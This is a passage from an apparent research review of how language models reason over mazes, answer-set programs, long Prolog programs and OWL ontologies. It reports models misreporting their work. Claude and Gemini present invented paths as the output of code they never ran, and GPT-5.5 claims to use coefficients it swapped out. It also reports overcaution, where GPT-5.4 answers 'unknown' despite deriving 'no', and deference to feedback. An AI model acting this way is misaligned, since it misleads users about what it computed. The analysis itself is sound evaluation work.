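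They compared three conditions. In the first, the model reasoned in prose. In the second, it wrote a breadth-first search and worked out the program's path without running it. (This search checks every position reachable in one step, then in two, and so on, so the first path it finds to the exit is a shortest one.) In the third, a Python interpreter ran the program and returned the output to the model, which could then correct its mistakes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted 15 mazes of each size in each condition.

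| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8 × 8, one key | 10 × 10, two keys | 12 × 12, three keys | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 87% | 93% | 33% | 71% |
| Code, not run | 100% | 40% | 27% | 56% |
| Code, run with feedback | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Claude often wrote a correct search program but invented its output, reporting a path the search would never produce. Some of these paths went through walls or jumped between cells that do not touch, and many went through locked doors without the key.

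Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same pattern, scoring 75% in prose, 60% with code it did not run and 100% with code it ran. (Some of its detailed scores, such as 50%, are impossible with 15 mazes, so a few trials must be missing.) The drop from prose to unexecuted code could be chance (p = 0.19 for Claude), but the rise from 56% to 100% could not.

### When newer models simulate a program

Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved the original mazes in every condition, so Gasparro and Ciancarini tested them on ten harder mazes per condition, each with four keys. Gemini 3 Flash found a valid path every time, but when it used code it did not run, its paths were on average 4% longer than the shortest. A correct breadth-first search always returns a shortest path, so the longer paths cannot be the output of one, even though they reach the exit.

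In one maze, Gemini's path took 52 steps when 42 were enough. At step 14, the path crossed a cell containing a key, which Gemini's own program would have picked up automatically, but Gemini later made a five-step detour to collect it. The answer was valid, but Gemini's claim about where it came from was false because Gemini had not solved the maze with the method it wrote.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0 out of 10 in this condition because it used up its limit of 32,000 tokens (the word fragments that models write in) without giving any path. In one trial with a higher limit, it wrote about 127,000 tokens, including repeated statements that it would write a search and trace it, but it never wrote the search. Claude scored lower than Gemini but reported no invented path. Claude solved all ten mazes when Python ran its code.

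Gasparro and Ciancarini attribute the errors to models being unable to tell what they have computed from what merely seems plausible. An anonymous reviewer of their submission to Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence proposed the simpler explanation that simulating a large search exceeds the model's capacity. The reviewer pointed out that both older models scored 100% on the smallest mazes without running their code, and got worse as the number of states grew. The rise in fabrication with solver decisions in SATQuest also fits this explanation. But limited capacity explains why a model fails to get the result, not why Gemini reported a path as the program's output when it could have said that it had solved the maze another way.

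### From 13% to 97% on answer-set programs

Gasparro and Ciancarini repeated the comparison with answer-set programming, in which a person or model states what a solution must satisfy and a solver finds it. The rules look like Prolog, but the solver returns whole solutions, called answer sets, instead of answering one query at a time. The earlier scheduling problem, where Bob cannot share a shift with Alice or Carol, could look like this:

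```
employee(alice).  employee(bob).  employee(carol).
1 { shift(P, morning) ; shift(P, evening) } 1 :- employee(P).
:- shift(bob, S), shift(alice, S).
:- shift(bob, S), shift(carol, S).
```

The second line gives each employee exactly one shift. A line that starts with `:-` forbids whatever follows it. The solver finds two answer sets. In each, Bob works one shift and the other two employees work the other.

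The real problems had 10 or 14 jobs to schedule on three or four machines. Some jobs had to precede others, no machine could run two jobs at once, and the deadline left no slack. Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted 30 trials per condition, and the solver was Clingo.

| Condition | Correct schedules |
|---|---|
| Prose | 23% |
| Answer-set program, not run | 13% |
| Answer-set program, first run | 47% |
| Answer-set program, up to three runs with feedback | 97% |

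Many of the failures were omissions. In 13 of the 23 failed prose attempts, Claude left at least one job out of the schedule. In 14 of the 26 failed attempts with unexecuted programs, two jobs overlapped on a machine because the program did not fully state the rule against it.

Gasparro and Ciancarini credit the whole rise from 13% to 97% to the loop of running, feedback and correction. The reviewer rightly objected that the rise to 47% comes from handing the computation to Clingo, and that only the rest comes from the loop. Even the rest may depend less on the content of the feedback than it seems. If each attempt had an independent 47% chance of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed 85% of the time with no more feedback than "wrong, try again". The experiment did not test retries with such minimal feedback.

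Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, measured the effect of running code without feedback. Six models attempted 1,113 algorithmic problems, scoring 17.2% when they reasoned in prose, 17.4% when they wrote code and simulated it, and 48.8% when Python ran their code once. The last two conditions used the same programs, so the 31-point gap comes entirely from whether the model or Python executed them. In 33.1% of cases, the program gave the right answer and the model's simulation gave a wrong one. The reverse happened in 1.6%.

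The absolute scores are probably too low. Every method scored zero on 106 of the problems, including sorting tasks that take a few lines of Python, which suggests a fault in the grading or the answer format. The gap was smaller for GPT-5.4. On a subset of the problems, it scored 41.4% when it simulated its code and 54.0% when Python ran it.

### A real run of the wrong program

As with Prolog and Prover9, the result of a real run is reliable only if the program is correct. If a model left out the last line of the scheduling program, the solver would find four answer sets, two of which put Bob and Carol on the same shift.

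Claude's first answer-set programs failed in this way. Gasparro and Ciancarini report that every first-run failure came from an incomplete rule against overlaps, and none from bad syntax. They count 19 such failures, although a success rate of 47% implies 16. They also write that Clingo's output showed which constraint each schedule broke. Clingo cannot do this for a constraint missing from its program, so the feedback presumably came from a separate check against the original problem. Someone had therefore already formalised the premises correctly for the checker. A user with only the English problem and the model's program has no such check, and could expect a success rate closer to 47%.

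Tong and colleagues found a similar limit. When Python ran the code, 70% of the failures were programs that finished but gave a wrong answer, and only 9% were syntax errors.

GPT-5.5 made a mistake of this kind in the study by Ran and colleagues. One problem asked how far pollution would spread on an overcast night and specified Turner's coefficients. GPT-5.5 wrote a program that used a more familiar set, by Briggs, and said that it had used Turner's. The program did run and its arithmetic was correct, but GPT-5.5 had omitted a stated premise and misreported what it had done. A reader could discover the substitution from the code but not from the explanation.

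Training data made from real runs also depends on the program. *The Imitation Game* (2026) describes a method that records a program's intermediate states and turns them into a written trace, so that the trace contains no invented steps. If the program is wrong for the problem, the recorded steps are wrong for it too.

Even a correct program may not supply the reasoning a problem needs. *From Proof to Program* (2025) examines competition mathematics problems on which models use a code interpreter properly and the code runs without error. Some models search numerically for the answer and skip the argument that would justify it. For example, a program may correctly find that a property holds for the first thousand whole numbers. A model that then concludes the property holds for every whole number has gone beyond what it computed.

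## Facts declared missing in long Prolog programs

Language models tracing a long Prolog program by hand may have to look up thousands of facts, and they often report that a fact is missing when it is there. Al-Negheimish and colleagues measured this problem with ProLong, a set of 2,400 queries to computer-generated Prolog programs. The programs are already in a formal language, so the models had nothing to translate. The predicates have meaningless names such as `p` and `q`, so the models' general knowledge could not affect their answers.

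### How the programs are built

The generator starts with a statement that will be provable, such as `p(o1,o2)`, and writes a rule for it with a random number of conditions, usually about two. It then does the same for each condition until every branch ends in a fact. At least one branch reaches the chosen depth, and the others stop at random points. No predicate has more than one rule, and no rule is circular or contains a negation, so Prolog never has to back up and try a different rule.

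To make an unprovable query, the generator copies the facts for a different set of objects and changes one argument in one copied fact. It then shuffles all the rules and facts into one program, which serves both queries. Here is an unshuffled program of this kind, with rules adapted from an example in the paper:

```
p(A,B) :- q(B,A), s(A).
q(A,B) :- r(A), t(B).
t(A) :- u(A).
u(A) :- v(A).
s(o1).   r(o2).   v(o1).    % facts for p(o1,o2)
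s(o3).   r(o4).   v(o4).    % facts for p(o3,o4), with v(o3) changed to v(o4)
```

Prolog proves `p(o1,o2)` by backward chaining:

| Goal | What Prolog finds | Goals left |
|---|---|---|
| p(o1,o2) | the rule for p | q(o2,o1), s(o1) |
| q(o2,o1) | the rule for q | r(o2), t(o1), s(o1) |
| r(o2) | a fact | t(o1), s(o1) |
| t(o1) | the rule for t | u(o1), s(o1) |
| u(o1) | the rule for u | v(o1), s(o1) |
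| v(o1) | a fact | s(o1) |
| s(o1) | a fact | none |

The longest path applies four rules, so the proof has depth four. For `p(o3,o4)`, the steps are the same until Prolog needs `v(o3)`. The program contains `v(o1)` and `v(o4)` but not `v(o3)`, so the query fails.

The first rule swaps its arguments, which gives a model another way to go wrong. A model that missed the swap when proving `p(o1,o2)` would look for `r(o1)`, not find it in the program, and answer "unprovable". It would have invented a requirement instead of overlooking a fact.

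The proof needs every rule in the program but only about half the facts, because the rest belong to the other query. Al-Negheimish and colleagues write that it needs every fact as well, but the dataset's statistics confirm the lower figure. A typical program of depth 22 has 5,604 predicates and about 2,425 rules, which leaves about 3,180 predicates that only facts can establish. It has 6,381 facts, about two for each of those predicates. A model therefore cannot succeed by finding a few relevant lines, and every fact it needs has a near-copy about other objects.

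### Accuracy at each depth

ProLong has 100 programs at each even depth from 0 to 22, with one provable and one unprovable query per program. The table gives median sizes and the time that SWI-Prolog, a widely used Prolog system, took to answer a provable query.

| Depth | Tokens | Rules | Facts | SWI-Prolog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 133 | 0 | 2 | 0.03 s |
| 4 | 351 | 9 | 26 | 0.03 s |
| 10 | 2,543 | 95 | 268 | 0.05 s |
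| 16 | 17,059 | 666 | 1,788 | 0.13 s |
| 22 | 62,071 | 2,425 | 6,381 | 0.42 s |

The eight models, which date from February to April 2026, were GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and three Qwen models. Even the longest programs were well within the context lengths that the models' developers claim.

All eight models were close to perfect on the shallowest programs, so they could read Prolog. Beyond depth 10, most were near 50%, the score expected from guessing. Claude Opus 4.7 was about as accurate as GPT-5.5 through depth 12, got much worse between depths 14 and 16, and was near chance at depth 22. GPT-5.5 stayed accurate up to depth 16 and scored 67% at depth 20. With 200 queries per depth, the 95% confidence interval for that score is about 60% to 73%, so GPT-5.5 was still better than chance. *Reasoning Models Lose their Way with Long Deduction*, an earlier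 version of the study by Alnegheimish, Ilieva and Kim, reported that every model eventually fell to chance.

The models could write up to 64,000 tokens per answer, or 82,000 for the Qwen models. The Qwen3.5 models often reached this limit without answering, even at depth 10. Al-Negheimish and colleagues suggest that a higher limit might improve accuracy on deep programs. It probably would not have helped GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Opus 4.7 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which averaged fewer than 20,000 tokens at every depth, well below the limit. These models could not normally have written out a full proof at depth 22, because it involves about 5,600 predicates and 20,000 tokens allow fewer than four for each, which is hardly enough to write `v(o1)`.

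### The bias towards "unprovable"

Half the queries at each depth are provable, but many of the models answered "unprovable" more often as depth grew. By depths 16 to 18, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 gave this answer to the great majority of queries. GPT-5.5 had a milder form of this bias. Al-Negheimish and colleagues call the bias "conservative" and suggest that the models are in effect giving up when a proof gets too long to follow.

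A model that never stopped early could show the same bias toward "unprovable". Overlooking a needed fact can only turn "provable" into "unprovable", and a deep proof offers many chances to overlook one. Suppose a model checks every fact it needs but wrongly reports one in a thousand as missing. If these errors are independent, it would find every fact 87% of the time at depth 10, where a typical proof needs about 134 facts, but only 4% of the time at depth 22, where it needs about 3,180. It would still be right about nearly every unprovable query. However, most models' traces at the greatest depths were too short to have covered every fact, so stopping early probably explains part of the bias there.

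A general preference for negative answers might also contribute. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models leaned towards "no" whether it meant agreement or disagreement, though only in English. ProLong always asks for 1 if the query is provable and 0 if not. Asking half the time whether the query is *un*provable would show whether the models prefer the negative answer or fail to find the proof. Telling models not to invent facts may make the problem worse, since in *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) ChatGPT-5-mini began to fail in parts of long documents when given such an instruction.

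### Right answers for wrong reasons

Al-Negheimish and colleagues examined the reasoning of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 at depth 22 to find out why the models answered "unprovable". The researchers had DeepSeek's full traces but only summaries of GPT-5.5's. GPT-5.5 extracted the reason given in each response and judged whether it was valid, and the researchers checked 10% of the problems by hand.

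DeepSeek wrongly labeled 97 of the 100 provable queries "unprovable" and listed conditions as unmet when the program satisfied them. It gave the same answer, correctly, to 91 of the 100 unprovable queries. Because it gave this answer slightly more often when it was wrong, the 91% score doesn't show that it could distinguish unprovable queries from provable ones. Only about ten of the 91 correct responses (11%) named the fact that was actually missing.

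GPT-5.5 answered "unprovable" correctly 84 times, with these reasons:

| Reason in the summary | Responses |
|---|---|
| The fact that is actually missing | 34 |
| Something else, which is in fact provable | 21 |
| A vague or incomplete argument | 15 |
| None, only the answer | 14 |

Of the 50 responses that did not name the missing fact, 21 were clearly right for the wrong reason. In these, a quarter of the total, GPT-5.5 blamed the failure on something that was in fact provable. The other 29 gave no specific reason, but GPT-5.5 may still have identified the missing fact in its hidden trace and left it out of the summary. When GPT-5.5 wrongly answered "unprovable", its summaries typically began the proof correctly and then claimed that a necessary fact was missing or that no rule supported it.

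Using GPT-5.5 to grade its own summaries is less of a problem here than it might be elsewhere, because the generator determines which fact is missing and the grader only has to check whether the response names it. An ordinary text search could grade most responses. For comparison, when SWI-Prolog cannot prove a query, its search ends at the goal it could not satisfy, so the missing fact appears in a log of the search.

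### Separating length from depth

Deeper programs in ProLong are also longer, with a correlation of 0.97 between depth and length. In a statistical model fitted to the results, length accounted for almost all of the decline, but the correlation was too high to separate the two effects reliably. Al-Negheimish and colleagues therefore generated 50 programs of depth 10 and asked about statements at different depths within each. In the small program above, `p(o1,o2)` has depth four, `q(o2,o1)` three, `t(o1)` two, `u(o1)` one and `v(o1)` zero.

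The table gives the average accuracy of the four models in this experiment, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the three Qwen models.

| Depth of query | Original programs: tokens | accuracy | Programs of about 2,600 tokens: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 133 | 99.1% | 85.5% |
| 2 | 197 | 99.1% | 83.3% |
| 4 | 351 | 97.8% | 77.3% |
| 6 | 690 | 89.5% | 76.5% |
| 8 | 1,329 | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| 10 | 2,543 | 69.8% | 68.3% |

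At depth zero, the longer program lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points. Increasing the depth from zero to ten at the same length lowered it by another 17. In the statistical analysis, both effects were significant and similar in size.

A query of depth zero needs no deduction. The model only has to determine whether one statement appears in a list of about 268 facts, yet the four models got 14.5% of these queries wrong on average. Error rates differed widely between models, and Qwen3.5-4B, by far the smallest, was the weakest.

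In this experiment, deeper queries still involve both longer chains of rules and more facts in total. Comparing deep, narrow proofs with shallow, wide ones that use the same number of facts would separate the effects of the two.

Software tasks show a similar effect of depth. In *ProgramDistill* (2026), AI models had to restore a program through a series of repairs that depended on one another. Average scores fell by 31.5 to 58.4 points between depth one and depth eight among runs with similar prompt lengths, so longer prompts did not explain the decline.

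Longer input can also reduce a model's accuracy when the model easily finds the facts. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted filler between the facts of a problem and the question. With about 30,000 tokens of input, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%.

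One of their examples closely resembles the errors on ProLong. The problem gives x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46, followed by 25,000 blank spaces and a question about the value of x3. The model wrote that x2 equals 100. Three steps later it wrote that it did not have the value of x2, and concluded that it was impossible to determine x3 without more information. Some of the facts that models call missing in ProLong may also be ones they had already found. Larger models did better with blank filler. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 made no errors when adding three listed numbers, even with 30,000 tokens of blank filler.

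### Finding relevant statements among similar ones

In ProLong, researchers have to infer from a model's answer and trace what it overlooked. *Logic Haystacks* (Sileo, 2026) tests this more directly by asking models only to name the premises that matter. In one small example, the premises are that all happy people are rich (L0), that Mary is happy (L1) and that Nina is rich (L2). The model has to say which lines together contradict the hypothesis that Mary is not rich. The correct answer is L0 and L1.

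The real problems have 8 to 2,048 sentences, or up to about 25,000 tokens. They reuse a limited stock of names and properties, so irrelevant lines look much like relevant ones. Long texts tend to contradict themselves, so Sileo merged shorter ones, used the theorem prover Vampire to find the sentences responsible for each contradiction, and removed sentences until the text was consistent. Sileo then used Vampire to check that removing any one line of evidence also removed the contradiction with the hypothesis, which ensures that each problem has only one correct answer. The shorter versions of a problem leave out only irrelevant sentences, so the proof stays the same.

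Sileo tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and several Llama 3 models. All of them could almost perfectly find a single out-of-place sentence in at least 32,000 tokens of text. On Logic Haystacks, their performance was already breaking down at 128 sentences. With two lines to find among 1,024 sentences, none scored above 20%. The score is the number of correct lines named divided by the number of distinct lines named or needed, so naming one right line and one wrong line would score one third.

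The models did much better when Sileo replaced the irrelevant sentences with sentences from Paul Graham's essays. Many tests of long inputs use such unrelated text as padding, so they probably overestimate how well models can find a premise in a real rulebook, where most of the rules resemble one another. Among similar sentences, the models often picked lines that were worded like the correct ones but did not contradict the hypothesis.

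These models are much older than the ones in ProLong, none is a reasoning model, and all were told to answer without explanation. Sileo reports that letting them reason step by step made little difference in early trials, but the results don't show how current reasoning models would do.

### Noticing what has been removed

To answer "unprovable" correctly, a model has to notice that something is missing, which is hard even when it has the complete original for comparison. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with about 10% of the lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. In one example, the original list is 117, 121, 125, 129, 133, 137 and the copy goes straight from 117 to 125, so the answer is 121. The documents were poems, number sequences and proposed code changes from GitHub. The prompts, which included both versions, averaged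 5,000 tokens.

The measure is the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is high only if both are high. Precision is the share of lines the model named that were missing, and recall is the share of missing lines that the model named.

| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code changes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3% | 95.4% | 30.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7% | 96.0% | 40.0% | 69.6% |
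| o3-mini | 65.0% | 78.1% | 38.9% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4o | 38.4% | 48.1% | 39.4% | 42.0% |

A simple program could solve all these problems in one pass through the two versions. The models also found added lines much more easily than missing ones. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from *Harry Potter* instead of removing lines, the three models they tested scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code changes.

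Part of this weakness has since disappeared. *Croissant Tasks* (2026), which proposes a standard format for describing AI tests, includes a rerun of AbsenceBench with Claude Sonnet 4. The model scored almost 99% on poems and 100% on numbers, but only 23% or 45% on code changes, depending on the prompt. The rerun processed the problems in batches, with automatic checks and repeated attempts, so its scores are not directly comparable with the original ones.

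The low scores on code changes came mostly from Claude listing lines as missing when they were present, the same kind of error as in ProLong. Claude named 93% or more of the missing lines with either prompt, but it listed an average of 13 or 26 lines per problem, depending on the prompt, when fewer than four were missing. The wording of the prompt was partly responsible, since the better result came from the prompt that explained more precisely which lines counted.

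Other recent models are still worse at detecting absences than additions. *The Text Uncanny Valley* (Tong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 on versions of both tasks that used contracts, code changes and school mathematics. On code changes, all three were nearly perfect at finding added lines, but none came close to that at finding missing lines.

### How well attention explains the errors

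Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause lies in attention, the mechanism that transformer language models use to draw on earlier text. For each new token, the network compares a representation of the information being sought with a "key" for every earlier token, and the tokens whose keys match best contribute most to the result. A removed line has no key in the shortened copy, so attention has nothing to match at the gap.

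To test this idea, they replaced each removed line with "missing line" in angle brackets. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score without reasoning rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, GPT-4.1-mini's from 35.5% to 52.1%, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2% to 62.1%. The explanation predicts these gains, but they are weak evidence for it because the markers also show where the gaps are and how many there are, which would help any reader, whatever mechanism it used.

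*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in medicine. Models were asked to check notes of medical consultations against the transcripts. Given a correct note and a flawed copy, they scored the flawed one lower 79% to 94% of the time when the flaw was an added or altered statement, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission. Guessing would give 50%. Rewording the question did not make the models usable for detecting omissions. The two methods that listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note helped somewhat, flagging 24.6% and 36.9% of the notes with omissions.

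These results show that models do better when they have something specific to look for, but they don't establish that attention is the reason. A model asked whether anything is missing may instead fail because it doesn't check the facts one by one.

ProLong's results are harder to explain this way. A model that needs `v(o1)` has a specific fact to search for, and the program contains it, so there are keys for attention to match. The explanation fits the models' failure to name the fact that was missing, but it doesn't predict that they will call a fact missing when it is there. To cover that error, the explanation would need a further assumption, perhaps that thousands of similar facts make the right match too weak to stand out.

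Another experiment by Du and colleagues suggests that distance also matters. They blocked all attention to the filler in two small open models, so the models could attend only to the facts and the question. Accuracy with 30,000 tokens of filler still fell by at least 7.9 percentage points on every task. Competition from the filler cannot explain this drop. Du and colleagues instead suspect a bias about token positions that models acquire in training.

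None of these researchers measured a model's attention when it overlooked a fact, so the explanation is still a hypothesis. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would be suitable for testing this hypothesis because its weights are public and it made this error on almost every provable query at depth 22. Researchers could compare its attention to a fact in traces where it uses the fact and in traces where it declares the fact missing.

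## "Unknown" where the ontology entails "no"

Language models also miss answers that follow from only a few statements. Qi, Xu and Li (2026), in *When Corrective Hints Hurt*, asked GPT-5.4 about small sets of business rules and found that it often answered "unknown" when the rules entailed "no". This resembles the bias towards "unprovable" on long Prolog programs, but these problems are far too short for length to be the cause. Qi and colleagues also tried three kinds of feedback, and found that telling the model the correct answer along with a true remark about logic worked less well than telling it only that it was wrong.

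### A customer who is not a VIP

An ontology is a formal description of the things in some domain and the relations between them. It defines classes, such as customers, and properties, such as the amount a customer has spent, and it can also record facts about individuals. Qi and colleagues used OWL 2 DL, a version of the Web Ontology Language restricted enough that a program can always determine whether a statement follows. In simplified notation, one of their ontologies contains these statements about a customer called c_a:

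```
hasSpend is functional
VIPCustomer = Customer with some hasSpend value above 1000
ActiveVIP = VIPCustomer and ActiveCustomer
ActiveCustomer and Blacklisted are disjoint
c_a is a Customer and an ActiveCustomer, with hasSpend 500
```

A functional property has at most one value for each individual, and disjoint classes have no members in common.

The ontology entails that c_a is not a VIP, although it does not state this directly. A VIP must have a spend above 1,000, but c_a has a spend of 500 and can have only one. Therefore, c_a is not an active VIP either. It is also not blacklisted, because it is active and the two classes are disjoint. Qi and colleagues call such conclusions entailed negations.

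The proof about VIP status needs the first line. Without it, customers could have several spends. Because OWL assumes an open world, c_a might then have another spend of 1,500 that the ontology does not list, and the correct answer would be "unknown". OWL requires a proof for "no" as well as for "yes", unlike Prolog, which assumes a closed world.

### Two tests for three answers

Qi and colleagues used HermiT, a theorem prover for OWL, to find the correct answers. Their program adds the claim to the ontology and tests whether the result is consistent (free of contradiction). It then replaces the claim with its negation and tests again.

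| With the claim added | With its negation added | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Contradictory | Yes |
| Contradictory | Consistent | No |
| Consistent | Consistent | Unknown |
| Contradictory | Contradictory | Error: the ontology contradicts itself |

Adding "c_a is a VIP" produces the contradiction between 500 and a value above 1,000. Adding "c_a is not a VIP" produces no contradiction, so the answer is "no". Prover9 attempts the same two refutations in LINC, but the last row also covers inconsistent premises.

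### The same error 99 times

The main test had 180 queries about 30 versions of this ontology. The customers spent less than the threshold, exactly the threshold or more than the threshold, and were active, blacklisted or neither. GPT-5.4 answered 79 queries correctly (43.9%). In 99 of its 101 errors, it answered "unknown" when the correct answer was "no". It never confused "yes" with "no". The correct answer was therefore "no" for at least 99 queries, so a program that always answered "no" would have scored at least 55%.

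Qi and colleagues noticed the error on a smaller development set and then generated the 180 queries from the template that had produced it, so the 43.9% doesn't estimate how well GPT-5.4 reasons about ontologies in general. Many of the queries also require the same proof with different numbers, because there are only nine combinations of spending and status. Qi and colleagues' 95% confidence interval of 36.8% to 51.2% treats the queries as independent, so it is probably too narrow.

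The error also occurs outside the template about customers and spending. On 18 queries about two hand-written ontologies, one for insurance and one for medicine, GPT-5.4 got 14 right and answered "unknown" instead of "no" on the other four. This sample is too small to estimate how common the error is.

Three other models did not show the pattern on the development set. GLM-5 got all 38 queries right, Kimi-K2.5 got 36 of 38, and MiniMax-2.7 got 29 of 30, apparently excluding replies in an unreadable format. But only one of the ten ontologies in that set was of the type used for the 180 queries, and Qi and colleagues did not run these models on the larger set. They did not test Claude or Gemini at all. So not all language models make this error, but we can't tell how many do.

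### Feedback with and without a hint

When GPT-5.4 gave a wrong answer, Qi and colleagues told it so and let it try again. They compared three versions of the feedback. The last column of the table assumes that each version started from the same 101 errors.

| Feedback after a wrong answer | Final accuracy | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.9% | – |
| Only that the answer was incorrect | 81.7% | 68 of 101 |
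| The correct answer | 97.8% | 97 of 101 |
| The correct answer and a hint | 67.2% | 42 of 101 |

The hint was to consider the open-world assumption, because "missing triples are not negations". A triple is a single fact in an ontology, such as c_a's spend of 500. The hint is true in an open world but irrelevant here, because the proof that c_a is not a VIP depends on a fact the ontology contains.

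With the hint, GPT-5.4 still gave the wrong answer to 59 queries. It answered "unknown" to 56 of them, even though the feedback included the reasoner's verified answer of "no", and gave malformed replies to the other three. The two versions of the feedback that included the correct answer differed only in the hint, so the drop of 30.6 percentage points is good evidence that the hint did harm.

The cause is less clear. Qi and colleagues suggest that mentioning the open world triggers a habit of hedging that overrides the model's own proof. A simpler explanation is that the hint sounds like an objection to the verdict. Someone told that the answer is "no", and then that missing facts do not justify a "no", could reasonably take the second statement as a reason to doubt the first.

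The study tested only one hint, so it does not show that explanations in general do harm. A hint that each customer has only one spend might well have helped, because it would point to the premise that matters. In other experiments, the effect of more detailed feedback depended on the task. When Stechly and colleagues told GPT-4 the first mistake in its answer instead of just that the answer was wrong, its score on plans for stacking blocks rose from 60% to 87%, but its score on graph colouring went from 38% to 37%. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that Llama 4 Maverick scored 26.7 points higher on a mathematics competition with detailed feedback than when told only that it was wrong.

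### Correction by elimination

The high scores after feedback are weaker evidence of reasoning than they seem. There are only three possible answers, and "incorrect" rules out one of them, so a model that had answered "unknown" and then guessed between "yes" and "no" would be right half the time. Stechly and colleagues point out that a model can solve any multiple-choice problem by elimination if it gets enough rejections and never repeats an answer, and with three options it needs at most two rejections.

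In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) compared models' corrections of their own errors with random guessing on a four-option test about mathematical reasoning. A model that knows its answer is wrong and picks one of the other three at random will be right 33.3% of the time. After being told their answers were wrong, GPT-4o corrected 33.4% of its errors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37.2% and DeepSeek-R1 41.3%. Two other models did much worse than guessing, at about 17%.

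GPT-5.4 corrected 67% of its errors when told only that they were wrong. A program that guesses at random and avoids only its latest answer would correct 75% on average after two rejections. GPT-5.4 must have repeated rejected answers, since two rejections would otherwise have left only the right one.

Most of the corrections seem to have come after the first round of feedback. Qi and colleagues describe up to three rounds, but they report an average of only 1.93 prompts per query with the hint. That is too low for all 59 uncorrected queries to have had three rounds, so the limit was probably two. If so, GPT-5.4 corrected about 65 of the 101 errors after the first "incorrect" and only two or three more after the second. The first figure is somewhat better than guessing, perhaps because GPT-5.4 could already detect that "yes" was wrong. When it did not change its answer after the first round,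 it seems to have usually kept that answer. Jiang and colleagues saw similar persistence on multiple-choice questions, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama models often stayed with one or two wrong options through as many as ten rounds.

The 97.8% is even weaker evidence of reasoning, because the feedback contained the answer. It mainly measures whether GPT-5.4 accepts a correction. If a reasoner has already established that the answer is "no", a user can take the answer from there, and the model's agreement adds little unless the user also wants an explanation in English.

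The design also could not reveal any harm from feedback, because only wrong answers received it. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5, a model that is now very old, on common-sense questions. Its score rose from 75.8% to 89.7% when it reconsidered only its wrong answers, but fell to 38.1% when it reviewed all of them. Newer models can gain from a challenge to every answer if they have enough tokens to reason. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) responded to each answer from Qwen3-4B, a small open model, by expressing doubt and asking whether it was sure. With up to 1,024 tokens for its reply, the model corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones, a net gain of 5.7 points. With only 96 tokens, it corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers, and its overall accuracy did not improve.

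A better test of GPT-5.4 would include false verdicts. If it accepted a false "yes" from the reasoner as readily as a true "no", its 97.8% would reflect deference. Even a low rate of acceptance would need careful interpretation. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) explains that how often a model changes its answer depends both on how strongly the feedback influences it and on how firmly it held the answer.

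### Overlooking a premise or failing to conclude

GPT-5.4 may have answered "unknown" because it omitted the premise that customers have only one spend. Without that premise, "unknown" is the correct answer. Consistent with this, GPT-5.4 argued in one reply after the hint that the absence of a fact cannot show that c_a is not an active VIP, and did not mention the recorded spend of 500.

Other replies contain neither an omission nor a fabrication. In one, GPT-5.4 used every premise it needed and invented none. It wrote that the spend property is functional, that a customer with a spend of 500 cannot also have one above 1,000, and that the customer "is not a VIPCustomer", but it still answered "unknown". GPT-4 made the opposite mistake in an answer about platypuses in LINC, concluding "false" after reasoning that supported "uncertain".

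Qi and colleagues call GPT-5.4's failure overcaution. The term is most useful for cases like this one, in which a model derives a definite answer but declines to give it. Omission can also produce "unknown", so someone has to read the model's reasons to tell the two apart. Qi and colleagues say that such replies were frequent after the hint but do not count them. The replies also followed feedback that stated the answer, which may have prompted GPT-5.4 to look for the proof. We therefore cannot tell how many of the original 99 errors were overcaution and how many were omissions.

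A third possibility is that GPT-5.4 answered "unknown" before it worked out the proof and could not go back to change the answer, because a language model writes from left to right. Qi and colleagues describe GPT-5.4 as deriving the negation and then answering "unknown", but in the replies they print in full, the answer comes before the reason.

This depends on whether GPT-5.4 reasoned privately before replying. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, the model's default reasoning effort is "none". Qi and colleagues used default settings through another company's gateway and do not report the effort level, so the model may not have reasoned privately in their tests.

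Answering first can make a model less accurate if it does not reason beforehand. *Thinking Out of Order* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that it reduced the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, by up to 67%. GPT-5.4 also replied in JSON, a structured format, but this is a less likely cause. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) found that when GPT-5.4-nano, a smaller version of the model, was asked to answer in JSON, its accuracy fell by half a point on mathematics and rose on science questions and logic puzzles.

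Putting the reason first might not be enough, because a model can settle on an answer before it writes any steps. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that replacing small models' written reasoning with dots changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and dataset.

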